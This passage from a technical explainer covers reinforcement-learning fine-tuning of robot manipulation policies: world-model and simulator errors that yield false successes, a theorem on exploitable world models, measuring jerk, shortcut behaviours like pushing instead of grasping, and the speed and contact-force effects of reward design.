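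| Original | For matching a real demonstration's contacts | 4 of 20 |
| Fitted to the demonstration | Hand-written | 10 of 20 |
| Fitted to the demonstration | For matching its contacts | 16 of 20 |

With the original shapes, the real block could hit the rim, twist in the gripper and jam. To find the cause, Kim and colleagues replayed the demonstration's recorded actions in the simulator. The simulated block slipped against the rim, although the real one had gone in, and its position was off by 13.1 mm on average. Fitting the shapes reduced this error to 9.1 mm, still much more than the gap around the block. But the simulated block now went into the hole as the real one had, which is probably what mattered.

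The experiment clearly shows that errors in simulated contact can make a real insertion fail. It is weaker evidence that the policy exploited those errors, because a policy that had only learned from inaccurate physics would fail in much the same way. *Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Manipulation Primitives for Robotic Assembly* (2023) reports similarly ambiguous failures. Its policies sometimes failed to align a real peg with its hole, which the paper tentatively attributes to simulated overlap and differences in object size.

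### How an imagined attempt becomes a false success

In a world model, errors can build up over a whole attempt. The world model in *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes a fixed reference image, the four latest frames and the robot's next eight actions, and generates the next eight frames.

1. The attempt starts from a recorded image of the table. The policy outputs eight actions that move the gripper towards the carrot.
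2. The world model generates eight frames. In the last one, the gripper is 3 mm closer to the carrot's centre than the real gripper would be.
3. The last four generated frames become part of the next input. The policy bases its next actions on them, and no camera image corrects the error.
4. After several more rounds the error has grown to 1 cm. The real fingers would close on the carrot's tip and knock it away. But in most of the training recordings, a gripper closing in roughly this position lifted the carrot, so the generated frames show a successful grasp.
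5. The remaining frames show a normal delivery, and the reward model gives the attempt a 1.

The reward model has made no mistake, because the last frame does show a carrot on a plate.

A learned world model becomes less accurate over longer attempts. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared generated videos with recordings of the same actions. On a measure of visual difference where 0 means identical, their world model scored 0.047 over 128 frames and 0.091 over 512. Accuracy also falls as training changes the policy, because its actions become less like those in the recordings.

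Chang and colleagues point out that if the world model raises the reward of every attempt in a GRPO group equally, the advantages stay the same, so the error does no harm. Training goes wrong when errors change how the attempts compare. For example, if all eight attempts in a group would fail on the robot but one appears to succeed in the world model, training strongly reinforces that one.

Chang and colleagues trained a policy only in a world model, on the object tasks of the LIBERO benchmark. Its apparent success rate reached about 85%, but its success rate in LIBERO's physics simulator, which stands in for the real world, stalled at 68.8%. The policy had started at 36.4%, so training in a flawed world model still helped a lot. How much it helps depends on the model's accuracy. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, the least accurate of three world models raised success on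 these tasks by 0.8 percentage points and the most accurate by 33.4.

### Restarting from recorded frames

WoVR limits these errors in two main ways. First, it starts some imagined attempts from recorded frames close to where the policy tends to fail, so the world model has less to generate before that point. Second, partway through training, it runs the improved policy in the true environment and retrains the world model on both the old and new recordings.

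Jiang and colleagues removed each measure in turn and averaged the results over two groups of LIBERO tasks:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Initial policy | 50.0% |
| World model never updated, 1,500 recordings | 75.8% |
| World model never updated, 2,500 recordings | 77.5% |
| Updated, but every attempt starts from the beginning | 79.7% |
| Full method, 1,500 recordings plus 1,000 new ones | 82.5% |

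Most of the improvement came simply from training in the world model. With the number of recordings held equal, the update added 5.0 points and the restarts added 2.8. Before the update, success in the world model could keep rising while true success lagged behind, but afterwards the two matched more closely.

WoVR also raised average success over three tasks on real robots, from 51.1% to 80.0% on a Franka arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise AgileX arm. It needs 2,500 recorded attempts for each group of ten LIBERO tasks, and someone has to choose a restart point for each task. But ordinary GRPO, trained on the same number of attempts in the true environment, averaged only 44.6% success over four groups of tasks, compared with 69.5% for WoVR.

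### Discounting unreliable predictions

HaWMPO keeps the world model fixed and tries to detect its errors. Chen and colleagues had the world model predict the results of recorded actions, then compared the generated frames with the real ones. From these comparisons, a detector learned to estimate how unreliable a generated clip is without seeing the real frames. During training, each reward R becomes

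(1 − α·H) · R

where H is the detector's score, from 0 (reliable) to 1, and α sets the strength of the discount.

The detector distinguished unreliable clips from reliable ones with an AUROC of 0.94 on 50 human-labelled clips. A standard measure of image quality scored 0.31, worse than chance, so a sharp picture does not indicate a correct prediction.

The effect on the policy was mixed. These are the success rates after 200 training steps, with α at 0.3:

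| LIBERO tasks | Without the discount | With the discount |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 64.0% | 61.6% |

Setting α to 1 raised success on the Goal tasks to 66.2%, but the team picked that value after comparing several on the same tasks. On a real G1 robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials and WoVR in 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

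The formula suggests why a mild discount does so little. Suppose every failure gets a reward of zero. If a false success is the only apparent success in its group, the discount has no effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks by the same factor. In a group of eight with one genuine success scored 0.1 and one false success scored 0.8, the false success still gets about 72% of the genuine one's advantage when α is 0.3. Raising α to 1 cuts that to about 8%, but it also removes much of the reward from imperfect clips that might still have been useful.

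### When exploitation is unavoidable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation in terms of how a model ranks policies. A world model is exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

J_real(A) > J_real(B) and J_model(B) > J_model(A)

Here J is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The reward function is the same on both sides, so only the predicted physics differs.

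The paper's main theorem applies whenever the set of policies includes every small adjustment of at least one policy. In that case, a world model reverses the ranking of at least one pair of policies unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does or rates them all the same. An engineer therefore can't get a model that misses some but not all of the differences between policies and never reverses a ranking.

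For each policy, the proof compares the small change that raises the real reward fastest with the one that raises the model's reward fastest. If the directions of these changes differ for some policy, that policy can be changed in a way that raises the model's reward while lowering the real one. If they agree for every policy, both rewards rank the policies identically. The result still holds when the set contains only nearly optimal policies.

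The outlook is a little better for reward hacking, where the reward is wrong instead of the physics. An earlier theorem by Skalse and colleagues shows that, for any finite set of policies and under mild conditions, there is a proxy reward that makes some policies tie but never reverses the ranking of any two. Such a proxy can be found by gradually changing the true reward into its opposite and stopping at the first new tie, before any policies have swapped places.

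This argument fails for world models because they consist of probabilities, which cannot be negative, so a world model has no opposite. The paper also gives a counterexample with two states and three policies. One policy always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and one does so in only one of the states. Their ranking is the same under all possible transition probabilities, so no coarse but safe model exists. Exploitation is also impossible here, so the example shows only that the guarantee is missing. A team that uses a world model to choose among ten saved policies may be fine, but no general theorem guarantees it.

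The paper does offer a guarantee if small reversals are acceptable. Let ε be the largest acceptable reversal, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Let δ be the model's largest error in the probabilities of what happens next, over all states and actions. No reversal is larger than ε in both the model and reality as long as the planning horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count, is at most

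H = ( (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ) / 2

The safe horizon is 11 steps if ε is 1 and δ is 0.01. With the same ε and a δ of 0.0001, it is 101 steps, so a model 100 times as accurate allows plans only about nine times as long.

Engineers can't directly apply the formula to their own systems, because the proofs cover only finite sets of states and actions, and δ is a worst case. A video model is probably badly wrong about at least one situation, which would put δ near 1 and the safe horizon at about two steps. The theorem also doesn't show whether training will lead to a reversal, or how much harm it would do. The formula is still a good reason to keep imagined attempts short.

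### Precautions and what they cost

In *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) shortened the imagined attempts by splitting a phone-packaging task into four stages, each with its own recorded starting points and reward. Success on the real robot rose from 30% to 75%. They also made the random variation in the policy's actions smoother, because jittery actions made the world model's predictions worse. The method requires someone to define the stages and their rewards, and a stage's reward may not measure whether the robot has left the phone in a good position for the next stage.

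Another precaution is to keep some real attempts in the training. Chang and colleagues replay recorded robot actions in the world model and compare the resulting advantages with the true ones. The comparison determines how much weight imagined attempts get and how many real ones to collect next. These are the results for folding T-shirts:

| Training | Robot attempts used | Success |
|---|---|---|
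| None (initial policy) | 0 | 58% |
| World model only | 0 | 68% |
| World model and robot, adjusted each round | 44 | 84% |
| World model and robot, half each | 80 | 84% |
| Robot only | 160 | 86% |

Each figure comes from one training run and 50 trials, so the last three are effectively equal. Even the gap between 68% and 84% could conceivably be due to chance. The adjusted mixture still needed a robot, but a round took about 40 minutes instead of 70.

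Co-training uses real demonstrations instead of real attempts. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, first trained policies to copy both real and simulated demonstrations. They then fine-tuned the policies on reward in a simulator, while a second term in the objective penalized departures from the real demonstrations. Across four real tasks, OpenVLA succeeded 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% after the copying stage alone. On one pick-and-place task, a different VLA succeeded 81.3% of the time, but only 6.3% when Shi and colleagues left the real demonstrations out of both stages. The simulated images also looked different from the real ones, so physics alone does not explain that gap. The method needs 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task and a simulated version of each scene.

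Engineers can also vary the simulated physics during training, so that a motion has to work under many values of friction or mass. Lowrey, Kolev and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement learning for non-prehensile manipulation*, trained policies for three small robots that work together to push an object. Training on a set of different simulated models made the policies more robust to modelling errors. Training this way usually takes longer and produces a more cautious policy, since the policy can't rely on any one value being right. Varying friction or mass doesn't correct errors that every version of the simulator shares. If bodies can overlap in all of them, the policy can still learn to push a peg through the wall of its hole.

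## Inspecting the motions for jitter, detours and shortcuts

A fine-tuned policy can open the right drawer but make the arm shake all the way there, even when the reward and physics are accurate. To find the shaking, an engineer has to look at the motion, first in videos and then in the logged positions of the arm.

### Why a reward for success allows shaking

When smooth and shaky successes begin from the same start, a pass-or-fail reward gives them the same advantage, so training reinforces both equally. Imitation training kept the motion close to the demonstrations, which were usually smooth. Reward fine-tuning removes that constraint unless the team uses a KL penalty or continues training on demonstrations.

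This freedom is harmful because exploration during training produces many shaky motions. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (Xie, Karol and Hodgins, 2026) describes how this happens for simulated characters and robots. The random noise in each action makes the commands jump back and forth. Some of these jumpy attempts earn high rewards, and training fits the policy to them. The resulting policy is often too sensitive to its inputs, so a slight change in a sensor reading changes the action a lot. On a real robot, sensor noise makes the shaking worse.

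Some methods freeze the initial policy and train a small network that adds a correction to each action. Consecutive corrections need not be consistent, so they can push the arm back and forth. Yu, Lei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Action Residuals* that random exploration with such corrections mostly produces fast jitter and few meaningfully different behaviours.

The robot's controller can then amplify the jitter. Many policies output a target position for each joint, and the controller computes the motor's torque as

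torque = Kp · (target position − actual position) − Kv · velocity

where Kp is the stiffness and Kv the damping. If the stiffness is 600 newton-metres per radian, a target that jumps by 0.01 radians, about half a degree, immediately changes the torque by 6 newton-metres. Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, point out that velocity commands have a milder effect, because a joint's position is the sum of many small movements. If the commanded velocity flips between +0.1 and −0.1 radians per second every 40 milliseconds, the joint moves back and forth by only about 0.004 radians.

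### Computing jerk from logged positions

Jerk can be computed from any four consecutive positions, p₀ to p₃, recorded at equal intervals Δt:

jerk = (p₃ − 3p₂ + 3p₁ − p₀) / Δt³

Suppose a gripper moves along a line, and a log with one reading every 0.05 seconds gives 0, 5, 11 and 15 mm.

1. The gripper covers 5, 6 and 4 mm between readings, so its speeds are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.08 m/s.
2. The speed changes by +0.02 and −0.04 m/s, so the accelerations are 0.4 and −0.8 m/s².
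3. The acceleration changes by −1.2 m/s² in 0.05 seconds, so the jerk is −24 m/s³.

At a steady speed, the third reading would have been 10 mm and the jerk zero, so a 1 mm wobble is enough to produce a jerk of 24 m/s³. For a real arm, the engineer calculates the jerk along all three axes, takes the length of the resulting vector at each step and averages these lengths over the execution.

A 1 mm error in the sensor has the same effect on computed jerk as a 1 mm wobble in the arm. When Yu and colleagues computed jerk on a real arm, the values varied so much from step to step that their standard deviation exceeded their mean. Averaging within each execution removed most of this variation.

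The logging rate also affects the measured jerk. With 30 readings per second instead of 20, the same 1 mm wobble gives 81 m/s³. Speed matters even more. Because the formula divides by time cubed, an arm that follows the same path twice as fast has eight times the jerk. Jerk figures from different studies are therefore rarely comparable, and even comparisons within one study require similar average speeds.

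Jerk also doesn't reveal slow errors. A wide detour can be smooth, so the path's length is worth comparing with that of the initial policy's path from the same start. To isolate fast shaking, engineers can use a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into oscillations of different frequencies. Xie and colleagues measure the share of the commands' energy above 10 Hz, roughly the fastest that people can control their own movements.

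### How much jerk reward fine-tuning adds

Li, Shi and colleagues (*SmoothVLA*, 2026) measured the gripper's jerk in two versions of OpenVLA on the simulated LIBERO tasks. One had only supervised fine-tuning, and the other was also fine-tuned on a pass-or-fail reward.

| LIBERO tasks | Supervised | Reward fine-tuned | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.337 | 0.360 | 7% |
| Object | 0.374 | 0.390 | 4% |
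| Goal | 0.383 | 0.407 | 6% |
| Long | 0.402 | 0.448 | 11% |
| Average | 0.374 | 0.402 | 7.5% |

The 7.5% increase in jerk is small, and the paper reports neither the number of training runs nor any uncertainty for this comparison. Jerk rose on all four groups of tasks, which is mild evidence that the effect is real. But a policy that followed the same paths 2.4% faster would show the same increase.

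The paths themselves are better evidence that the motion got worse. When putting a can of alphabet soup in a basket, the supervised policy moved in smooth curves, while the reward-fine-tuned policy made detours, doubled back and oscillated around the point where it grasped the can. The paper shows only one path for each policy, so it is unclear how common this was. Averaging jerk over the whole execution can hide a short burst of shaking, so jerk near the grasp is worth computing separately.

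### Rewarding smooth successes

Li and colleagues then added jerk to the reward:

R = S · (1 − λ · J)

Here S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, J is the average jerk of the execution and λ is 0.2. A failed execution gets no reward, however smooth it is, so the robot can't collect reward by standing still.

A success with a jerk of 0.3 gets a reward of 0.94, and one with a jerk of 0.5 gets 0.90. GRPO can magnify this small difference because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If all eight attempts in a group succeed, four at each level of jerk, the smoother ones get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If two of the eight fail and the successes split evenly, the smoother successes get about 0.63 and the other successes about 0.53, so the policy still learns mainly to succeed. The penalty therefore has most of its effect once the policy succeeds reliably, when a pass-or-fail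 reward would give it no learning signal.

λ has to suit how a team measures jerk. With λ at 0.2, a success gets a higher reward than a failure only if its jerk is below 5. Yu and colleagues measured averages of 10 m/s³ and more on another simulated task. On that task, the same λ would give a typical success a reward of −1 or less, and the policy would learn to fail.

The jerk penalty reduced jerk without reducing success. Li and colleagues report 13.8% less jerk than with ordinary reward fine-tuning and 4.5% less than with supervised fine-tuning. These percentages don't fit the averages in the table, since the first implies a jerk of about 0.347 and the second about 0.357. Both values are still below the supervised policy's 0.374.

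With the jerk term in the reward, success on the Spatial tasks averaged 85.6% over five runs, compared with 84.5% for the pass-or-fail reward. When the team rearranged the objects, success was 64.4% instead of 55.7%. Replacing the jerk term with random noise gave 83.2% and 51.8%, so the improvement doesn't come merely from varying the reward. All the tests ran in simulation, so they don't show whether the smoother policy would also do better on a real arm.

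### Changing the reward or changing where the policy learns

The jerk penalty in *SmoothVLA* did not reduce success, but smoothness can reduce it on more athletic movements. In *Athena-WBC*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated 80 kg humanoid to copy recorded human motions. The reward measured how closely the robot followed the recording at every moment, and the standard version also penalized effort and abrupt changes in its commands.

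Removing those penalties increased the high-frequency energy of the commands on 4,309 of 4,319 clips, and a measure of their jerk rose from 0.49 to 2.01. But the robot also followed the recordings better, and its success rate rose from 98.2% to 99.5% on one test set and from 91.8% to 95.3% on a harder one.

Even a reward that scores the robot's position at every moment can allow shaking, because a small, fast wobble hardly changes the distance from the target. The team removed the smoothness and effort penalties together, so the effect of the smoothness penalties alone is unknown from this experiment. The paper also gives no measurements from a real robot.

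Yu and colleagues kept the reward the same but changed what reinforcement learning adjusts. Their method, latent steering, compresses the features that the policy extracts from its observations into a short list of numbers called a latent (16 numbers on the task below). Reinforcement learning trains a small network to adjust the latent, and the frozen initial policy turns the adjusted latent into an action chunk. The robot's commands therefore still come from a network that learned its movements from demonstrations.

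They compared this method with adding corrections directly to the actions, on a simulated task of fitting a square nut onto a peg. They tested every policy on the same 150 starting layouts.

| Policy | Success | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 37.3% | 10.0 |
| Action corrections | 90.7% | 32.3 |
| Action corrections, best of four filters | 90.0% | 27.5 |
| Action corrections, weak smoothness loss | 96.0% | 29.7 |
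| Action corrections, strong smoothness loss | 73.3% | 19.2 |
| Latent steering | 98.7% | 19.7 |

Action corrections and latent steering used the same pass-or-fail reward and the same learning algorithm, so the gap between 32.3 and 19.7 comes from whether the learning adjusts the actions or the latent. On a real arm that placed half an orange on a juicer, jerk was 88.0 with action corrections and 46.3 with latent steering. Both policies moved at about 0.09 m/s on average, so speed doesn't explain the difference. Each real-arm figure comes from 20 executions of one trained policy.

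Latent steering still had about twice the jerk of the initial policy. The true increase may be smaller, because the team measured jerk only in successful executions, and the initial policy probably succeeded on the easier layouts. But a reward that only measures success doesn't discourage the remaining jerk. A team that wants both high success and smooth motion may have to change the reward, so that training discourages shaking, and also change where the policy learns, which determines how much shaking exploration produces.

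Keeping the initial policy frozen also limits what the robot can learn. On a task of putting banknotes into a wallet, the initial policy had never learned to flatten bent notes, and latent steering can't add that skill. Large adjustments also lower performance, because they produce latents the frozen network wasn't trained on. On the nut task, raising the scale of the adjustments from 0.2 to 0.5 cut the final success rate from 98% to 74%.

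### What each remedy costs

A filter is the easiest remedy to add, because it needs no retraining. It replaces each command with a weighted average of the last few. In the nut experiment, even the best filter lowered jerk by only about 15%. Filters also add delay, and Xie and colleagues warn that this makes the robot slower to react to disturbances. But when Yu and colleagues trained a real arm to flip a model egg with a spatula, the action corrections were too jittery to do the task without a filter.

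A smoothness penalty in the reward can reduce jitter much more, but its strength has to suit the task. Xie and colleagues penalized changes between consecutive actions while training a simulated human figure. The strongest penalty cut the share of energy above 10 Hz from 8.8% to 1.5% for walking and from 27.1% to 0.5% for table-tennis footwork, but it prevented the figure from learning a backflip. With a penalty one-tenth as strong, the figure learned the backflip, though more slowly, and the share of energy above 10 Hz for that motion fell from 26.6% to 2.8%.

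A smoothness loss is a separate term in the training objective that acts directly on the network's outputs. The algorithm can calculate how each weight affects this loss, whereas a penalty in the reward works only if exploration happens to find smoother behaviour. The CAPS method penalizes differences between consecutive actions and between actions in similar states. Grad-CAPS penalizes changes in the difference between consecutive actions. If the commands are 0, 1, 2 and 3, CAPS penalizes every step, while the Grad-CAPS penalty is zero because the commands change at a steady rate. Grad-CAPS therefore restricts large, fast movements less.

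On the humanoid, Grad-CAPS brought the jerk measure back down to 0.51, almost its level under the original penalties, and kept part of the tracking improvement. The success rate on the harder test set was 93.4%, between the 91.8% with penalties and the 95.3% without. But Jiang and colleagues found that some motions still swayed slowly, and strengthening the loss didn't remove the sway. This sway barely changes the commands from one step to the next, so neither kind of smoothness loss penalizes it much.

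Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, tested four smoothness losses on six simulated control tasks. With PPO on a one-legged hopping robot, all four reduced oscillation, but average reward fell by 6% to 19%. On a two-legged walker, their own method cut oscillation by about 80% and average reward rose by 18%. Rewards varied a lot between runs, so these changes are uncertain. On a simulated arm that lifted a cube, their method cut oscillation by 60% and barely changed average reward, but the spread in reward between runs doubled. Kwak and Hwang suspect that the smoothing restricted exploration and kept some runs from learning the task properly.

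Xie and colleagues propose a loss that penalizes the policy's sensitivity, meaning how much its actions change when its inputs change. One setting of the loss worked for all their tasks, including the backflip. But with an ordinary network, each round of training took about 1.5 times as long, and training needed almost twice as many rounds. They avoided most of this slowdown by using a simpler network designed for copying a reference motion, but that network doesn't directly suit a VLA.

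The choice of action space, meaning the kind of command the policy outputs, can also greatly affect how jerky the motion is. Azimi and colleagues trained policies in simulation to pick up a block and ran them on a real Franka arm. Policies that commanded changes in joint position and policies that commanded joint velocity both succeeded in all 12 trials, but median jerk was 52.6 m/s³ for position changes and 16.0 m/s³ for velocity.

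But the velocity policy also took longer, 3.6 seconds instead of 2.1. Following the same path at that slower pace would alone have made its jerk nearly five times lower, and the measured jerk was only 3.3 times lower. The picking task is therefore weak evidence that velocity commands are inherently smoother.

A second task, pushing a block for up to 12 seconds, is more convincing. The velocity policy had less jerk (14.3 compared with 24.4) and moved the block almost four times as far. It also had more collisions, with a median of 8 per trial compared with none. The team had lowered the stiffness of the position controller to prevent vibrations, which also made its contacts gentler.

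A team has to choose the action space early, because demonstrations recorded as target positions don't directly train a policy that outputs velocities. Switching later means converting the data and repeating the imitation stage.

### When a shortcut is a fault

A reward for success also leaves the policy free to change its method. *SimpleVLA-RL* reports "pushcut", a switch from grasping an object to pushing it, under training conditions that encouraged new methods. The training used a pass-or-fail reward and left out the KL penalty, partly to allow new behaviour. It also sampled actions more randomly than usual and let unlikely actions gain probability faster.

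With these settings, a rare accident can become the policy's usual method. For example, the gripper may sometimes miss its grasp and push the object to the goal instead. If pushing succeeds more often than grasping, it gets a higher average advantage and can replace grasping within a few hundred updates.

The paper presents pushcut as a discovery, and it may well be one. Pushing avoids failed grasps and can be quicker. Grasping may not have been necessary even though every demonstration showed it, because the demonstrator may have grasped out of habit or used a motion planner that always grasps. But pushing a full cup may spill it, and pushing a metal pot may scratch the table. If neither the instruction nor the reward rules out spills and scratches, a policy can cause them and still score 100%.

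An engineer can test a new method by changing what it relies on. Pushing relies on the friction under the object, so it is worth testing on a rougher or stickier surface. Some shortcuts work in simulation but fail on a real robot. In the block-picking experiment, policies that commanded changes in the gripper's position and orientation succeeded at least 98% of the time in simulation. On the real arm, they often dragged the block towards the robot's base before lifting it. Even after Azimi and colleagues limited how close to the base the gripper could move, the arm succeeded in only 5 of 12 trials.

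Other shortcuts fail when the object changes. In the egg-flipping task, the policy could turn over the rigid model egg by sliding the spatula just a few centimetres under it. This was no longer reliable with a real egg, which is much softer, and the policy succeeded in 5 of 10 trials.

If the new method is unacceptable, the reward has to include the missing requirement. In the picking task, a trial counted as a success only if the block rose to 17 cm, which rules out pushing it along the table. A small bonus for grasping is a weaker safeguard. In the simulator reward of Liu and colleagues, grasping and placing an object earns 1.1 and pushing it into place would earn 1.0, so a policy that pushes more reliably than it grasps could still learn to push. Forbidding a harmless shortcut forces the policy back to a method that may fail more often. If both methods are acceptable, it still matters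 whether the policy can grasp when something blocks the push, which depends on how many methods survive training.

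## Measuring speed and contact force

A smooth motion can still be too fast, and cameras show little about how hard a robot presses. Fine-tuning on reward can change both speed and contact force. Many reward functions give higher scores for finishing early, and most don't account for force unless an engineer adds a term for it.

### How rewards pay for speed

Many training set-ups multiply a reward by a discount factor, a number slightly below 1, once for every step before the robot earns it. With a discount of 0.99, a success worth 1 counts as 0.61 at step 50 and 0.37 at step 100. If failures earn nothing, a policy that always succeeds at step 100 scores the same as one that succeeds at step 50 but only 61% of the time. Engineers often include a discount to stabilize learning and may not intend to give up that much reliability for speed.

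The effect also depends on how often the robot acts. With a discount of 0.99 per step, each second of delay reduces the value of a success by about 10% at 10 steps per second and by 39% at 50 steps per second.

Amin and colleagues rewarded speed more directly for π∗0.6 by subtracting 1 from the reward at each step. At 50 steps per second, a robot that finishes in 5 seconds instead of 10 avoids a penalty of 250. The larger the penalty for failure, the less extra risk this gain justifies. If failure were penalized by 10,000, for example, the gain would offset about 2.5 extra failures per 100 attempts.

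The policy learns this preference from the advantage labels. The critic predicts how many steps remain until success, and the team compares its predictions 50 steps, or one second, apart. If it predicts 1,000 remaining steps now and 900 one second later, the robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, and the action's advantage is +50. Actions above a threshold get the positive label. The team usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's recent data qualified. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where training on demonstrations gave a reliable but slow policy, they let only about 10% qualify, which favoured the quickest progress more strongly.

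A pass-or-fail reward can favour speed even without a discount if attempts have a time limit, because an attempt that runs out of time counts as a failure.

### Pausing less or moving faster

An execution can take less time without the arm moving faster. Suppose a gripper travels 1.2 m in 10 seconds, including 4 seconds of pauses, so it averages 0.2 m/s while moving. Fine-tuning then cuts the total time to 6 seconds. The gripper still averages 0.2 m/s if the policy has stopped pausing, but if the 4 seconds of pauses remain, it covers the same distance in 2 seconds, at 0.6 m/s.

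Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so doubling the speed of a moving arm quadruples its kinetic energy, and tripling it multiplies the energy by nine. The peak force in a collision grows more slowly. If a mass m hits a surface that acts like a spring of stiffness k at speed v, the peak force is

F = v · √(k · m)

A 1 kg mass that hits a surface with a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre exerts a peak force of 25 N at 0.25 m/s and 50 N at 0.5 m/s. A real arm can press harder because its motors may keep pushing after the impact.

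*RL-100* (Lei, Li et al., 2025) fine-tuned diffusion policies on eight real tasks, such as folding a cardboard box and unscrewing a nut. For most tasks, the reward was 1 for a success, with a small penalty for each step and another for jittery actions. The final policies succeeded in all 1,000 test trials. On box folding, the fastest policy averaged 41.4 seconds, compared with 65.1 seconds for an imitation policy, and used 832 steps instead of 1,266. Both policies took about 50 milliseconds per step, so almost all of the time saved came from taking fewer steps.

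But the policy could have saved steps by hesitating less, taking a shorter path or moving further in each step. Lei and colleagues partly attribute the saving to less hesitation, which is plausible, but they report neither peak speed nor contact force. The imitation policy also used ordinary camera images while the fine-tuned one used 3D point clouds, so reward fine-tuning may not explain the whole gap.

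Failed attempts can also distort an average. In another of the team's tasks, the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a slot. The reward subtracts 1 for every step in which the block hardly moves, which directly discourages pauses. Including failures, attempts averaged 658 steps for an imitation policy that also used point clouds and 322 for the final policy. The imitation policy failed 36% of the time. If each of those failures ran to the limit of 1,000 steps, the policy's successes averaged about 466, and more than half of the apparent speed-up came from eliminating failures. The final policy was still quick, completing 20 pushes in the time the person who recorded the demonstrations needed for 17.

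Faster computation can also make the arm move faster if each command moves the gripper by a set distance, because the robot can send commands more often. Lei and colleagues point out that a robot running at 20 steps per second can follow the same path in half the time it needs at 10. They trained versions of their policies that produce an action in one denoising step instead of ten. For safety reasons, they did not test the one-step version on removing squeezed orange halves from a juicer. The demonstrations of that task contained sudden jumps in the gripper's pose, which the one-step version made worse.

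Amin and colleagues counted tasks per hour, which depends on both speed and reliability. On T-shirts and shorts, the count rose by 50% over two rounds of training. The success rate was already close to its maximum, so most of the increase probably came from faster folding. If the success rate had not changed, each item would have taken a third less time.

Amin and colleagues report no peak speeds or forces, but they found that high values of one run-time setting can lead to "overly aggressive motions". The setting lets engineers exaggerate the difference between what the policy does with the positive label and what it does without any label. Amin and colleagues kept to moderate values for this reason.

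In *SPEEDTUNING*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the arm itself move faster. They froze an imitation policy and trained a second network to set how fast the robot runs through the planned joint positions. Every 10 steps, the network takes in recent camera images and joint readings and outputs a speed multiplier v. Each step then earns a reward of α·v², where α sets the weight of speed against success. A plan of N steps takes N/v steps at speed v, so the total speed reward is α·N·v, which increases with speed. If each step earned α·v instead, the total would be α·N at any speed, and only the discount would favour going faster.

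The robot became more than 2.4 times as fast on each of six tasks, three of them on real hardware. Pouring almonds took 4 seconds (200 steps) instead of 10 (500 steps), even though the network learned to slow down while pouring. When disposing of a tea bag, the robot ran at twice the original speed for the grasp and four times the original speed for the final throw. If the arm kept up with those commands, its kinetic energy during the throw was 16 times what it would have been under the original policy.

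The speedup may still be harmless because the original motions were slow. A person steering this kind of robot needs more than 15 seconds to cut a piece of tape and stick it to a box, a task that takes less than 5 seconds by hand. Yuan and colleagues report speed only as a multiple of the original speed and don't report contact force.

These three papers contain no direct evidence that reward fine-tuning made a robot dangerously fast. They also don't show that the faster policies were safe, because none of the teams reported force or peak speed.

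### Taking an object from a person's hand

*ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured contact force. It trained a simulated UR3e, a small industrial arm, to pick up a small object from a person's open palm, represented by a flat 0.5 kg plate. The force limit was 50 N, taken from earlier studies as the point where contact becomes uncomfortable. The policies learned from scratch, so the experiment shows what a reward encourages, but not how fine-tuning would change a policy first trained on demonstrations.

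The simplest reward penalized the robot at every step for its distance from the hand and gave a bonus of 500 on contact. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bonus was worth about 430 at step 15 and 370 at step 30, so the robot earned a larger reward by arriving early. The reward did not depend on contact force, which exceeded 50 N in 52% of runs.

| Reward | Simulated runs above 50 N |
|---|---|
| Reaching the hand | 52% |
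| Reaching, plus a force term | 13% |
| Full reward | 0.2% |

The force term adds 50 − F on contact, where F is the force in newtons. A 10 N touch adds 40 to the reward, and a 60 N touch subtracts 10. These amounts are small compared with the bonus, and a 100 N impact still earns 450 in total. But the robot gets the bonus for any contact, so the force term makes a gentle touch worth more than a hard one. Adding the force term did not change the completion time, so the hard impacts under the first reward had not made the robot noticeably faster.

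The full reward doubles the weight of the force term, discourages abrupt changes between actions, and encourages large steps far from the hand and small ones near it. The force term alone therefore does not explain the drop from 13% to 0.2%. Doubling the force term's weight without the other changes made the robot overly cautious. With the full reward, the median peak force was below 10 N, and the robot completed the task in about 87% of runs.

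Only the policy trained on the full reward ran on a real arm, and it ran with an extra safeguard, which slows any command that would give the gripper more than 0.30 joules of kinetic energy. For the 0.93 kg mass the team used in its calculation, that limit corresponds to a speed of about 0.8 m/s. In 360 handovers with 12 people, the force stayed below 10 N every time and below 7 N in 95% of handovers.

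These trials show that the policy and the safeguard work together, but not how much the reward contributed. The energy limit alone does not guarantee a force below 50 N. By the spring formula, a 0.30-joule impact stays below 50 N only if the contact stiffness is less than about 4.2 newtons per millimetre. The measured forces were much lower, probably because the arm had already slowed before it touched the hand. The team also asked the participants to be careful, and some moved their hands slightly to help the robot.

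### Hitting a bell from the side

A preference for speed can also change the direction from which a robot makes contact. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a real Franka arm to press a bell. The robot has to press from above, because a push from the side can tip the bell over. A classifier gives a reward of 1 when the bell has been pressed, and later rewards count for less. During training, a person takes over with a hand controller when the gripper moves into an unsafe position.

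A policy trained without the team's method for learning from these corrections tended to rush towards contact and often moved sideways near the bell. A discounted reward would encourage this. If a sideways approach saves 10 steps and the discount factor is 0.99 per step, a success is worth about 10% more.

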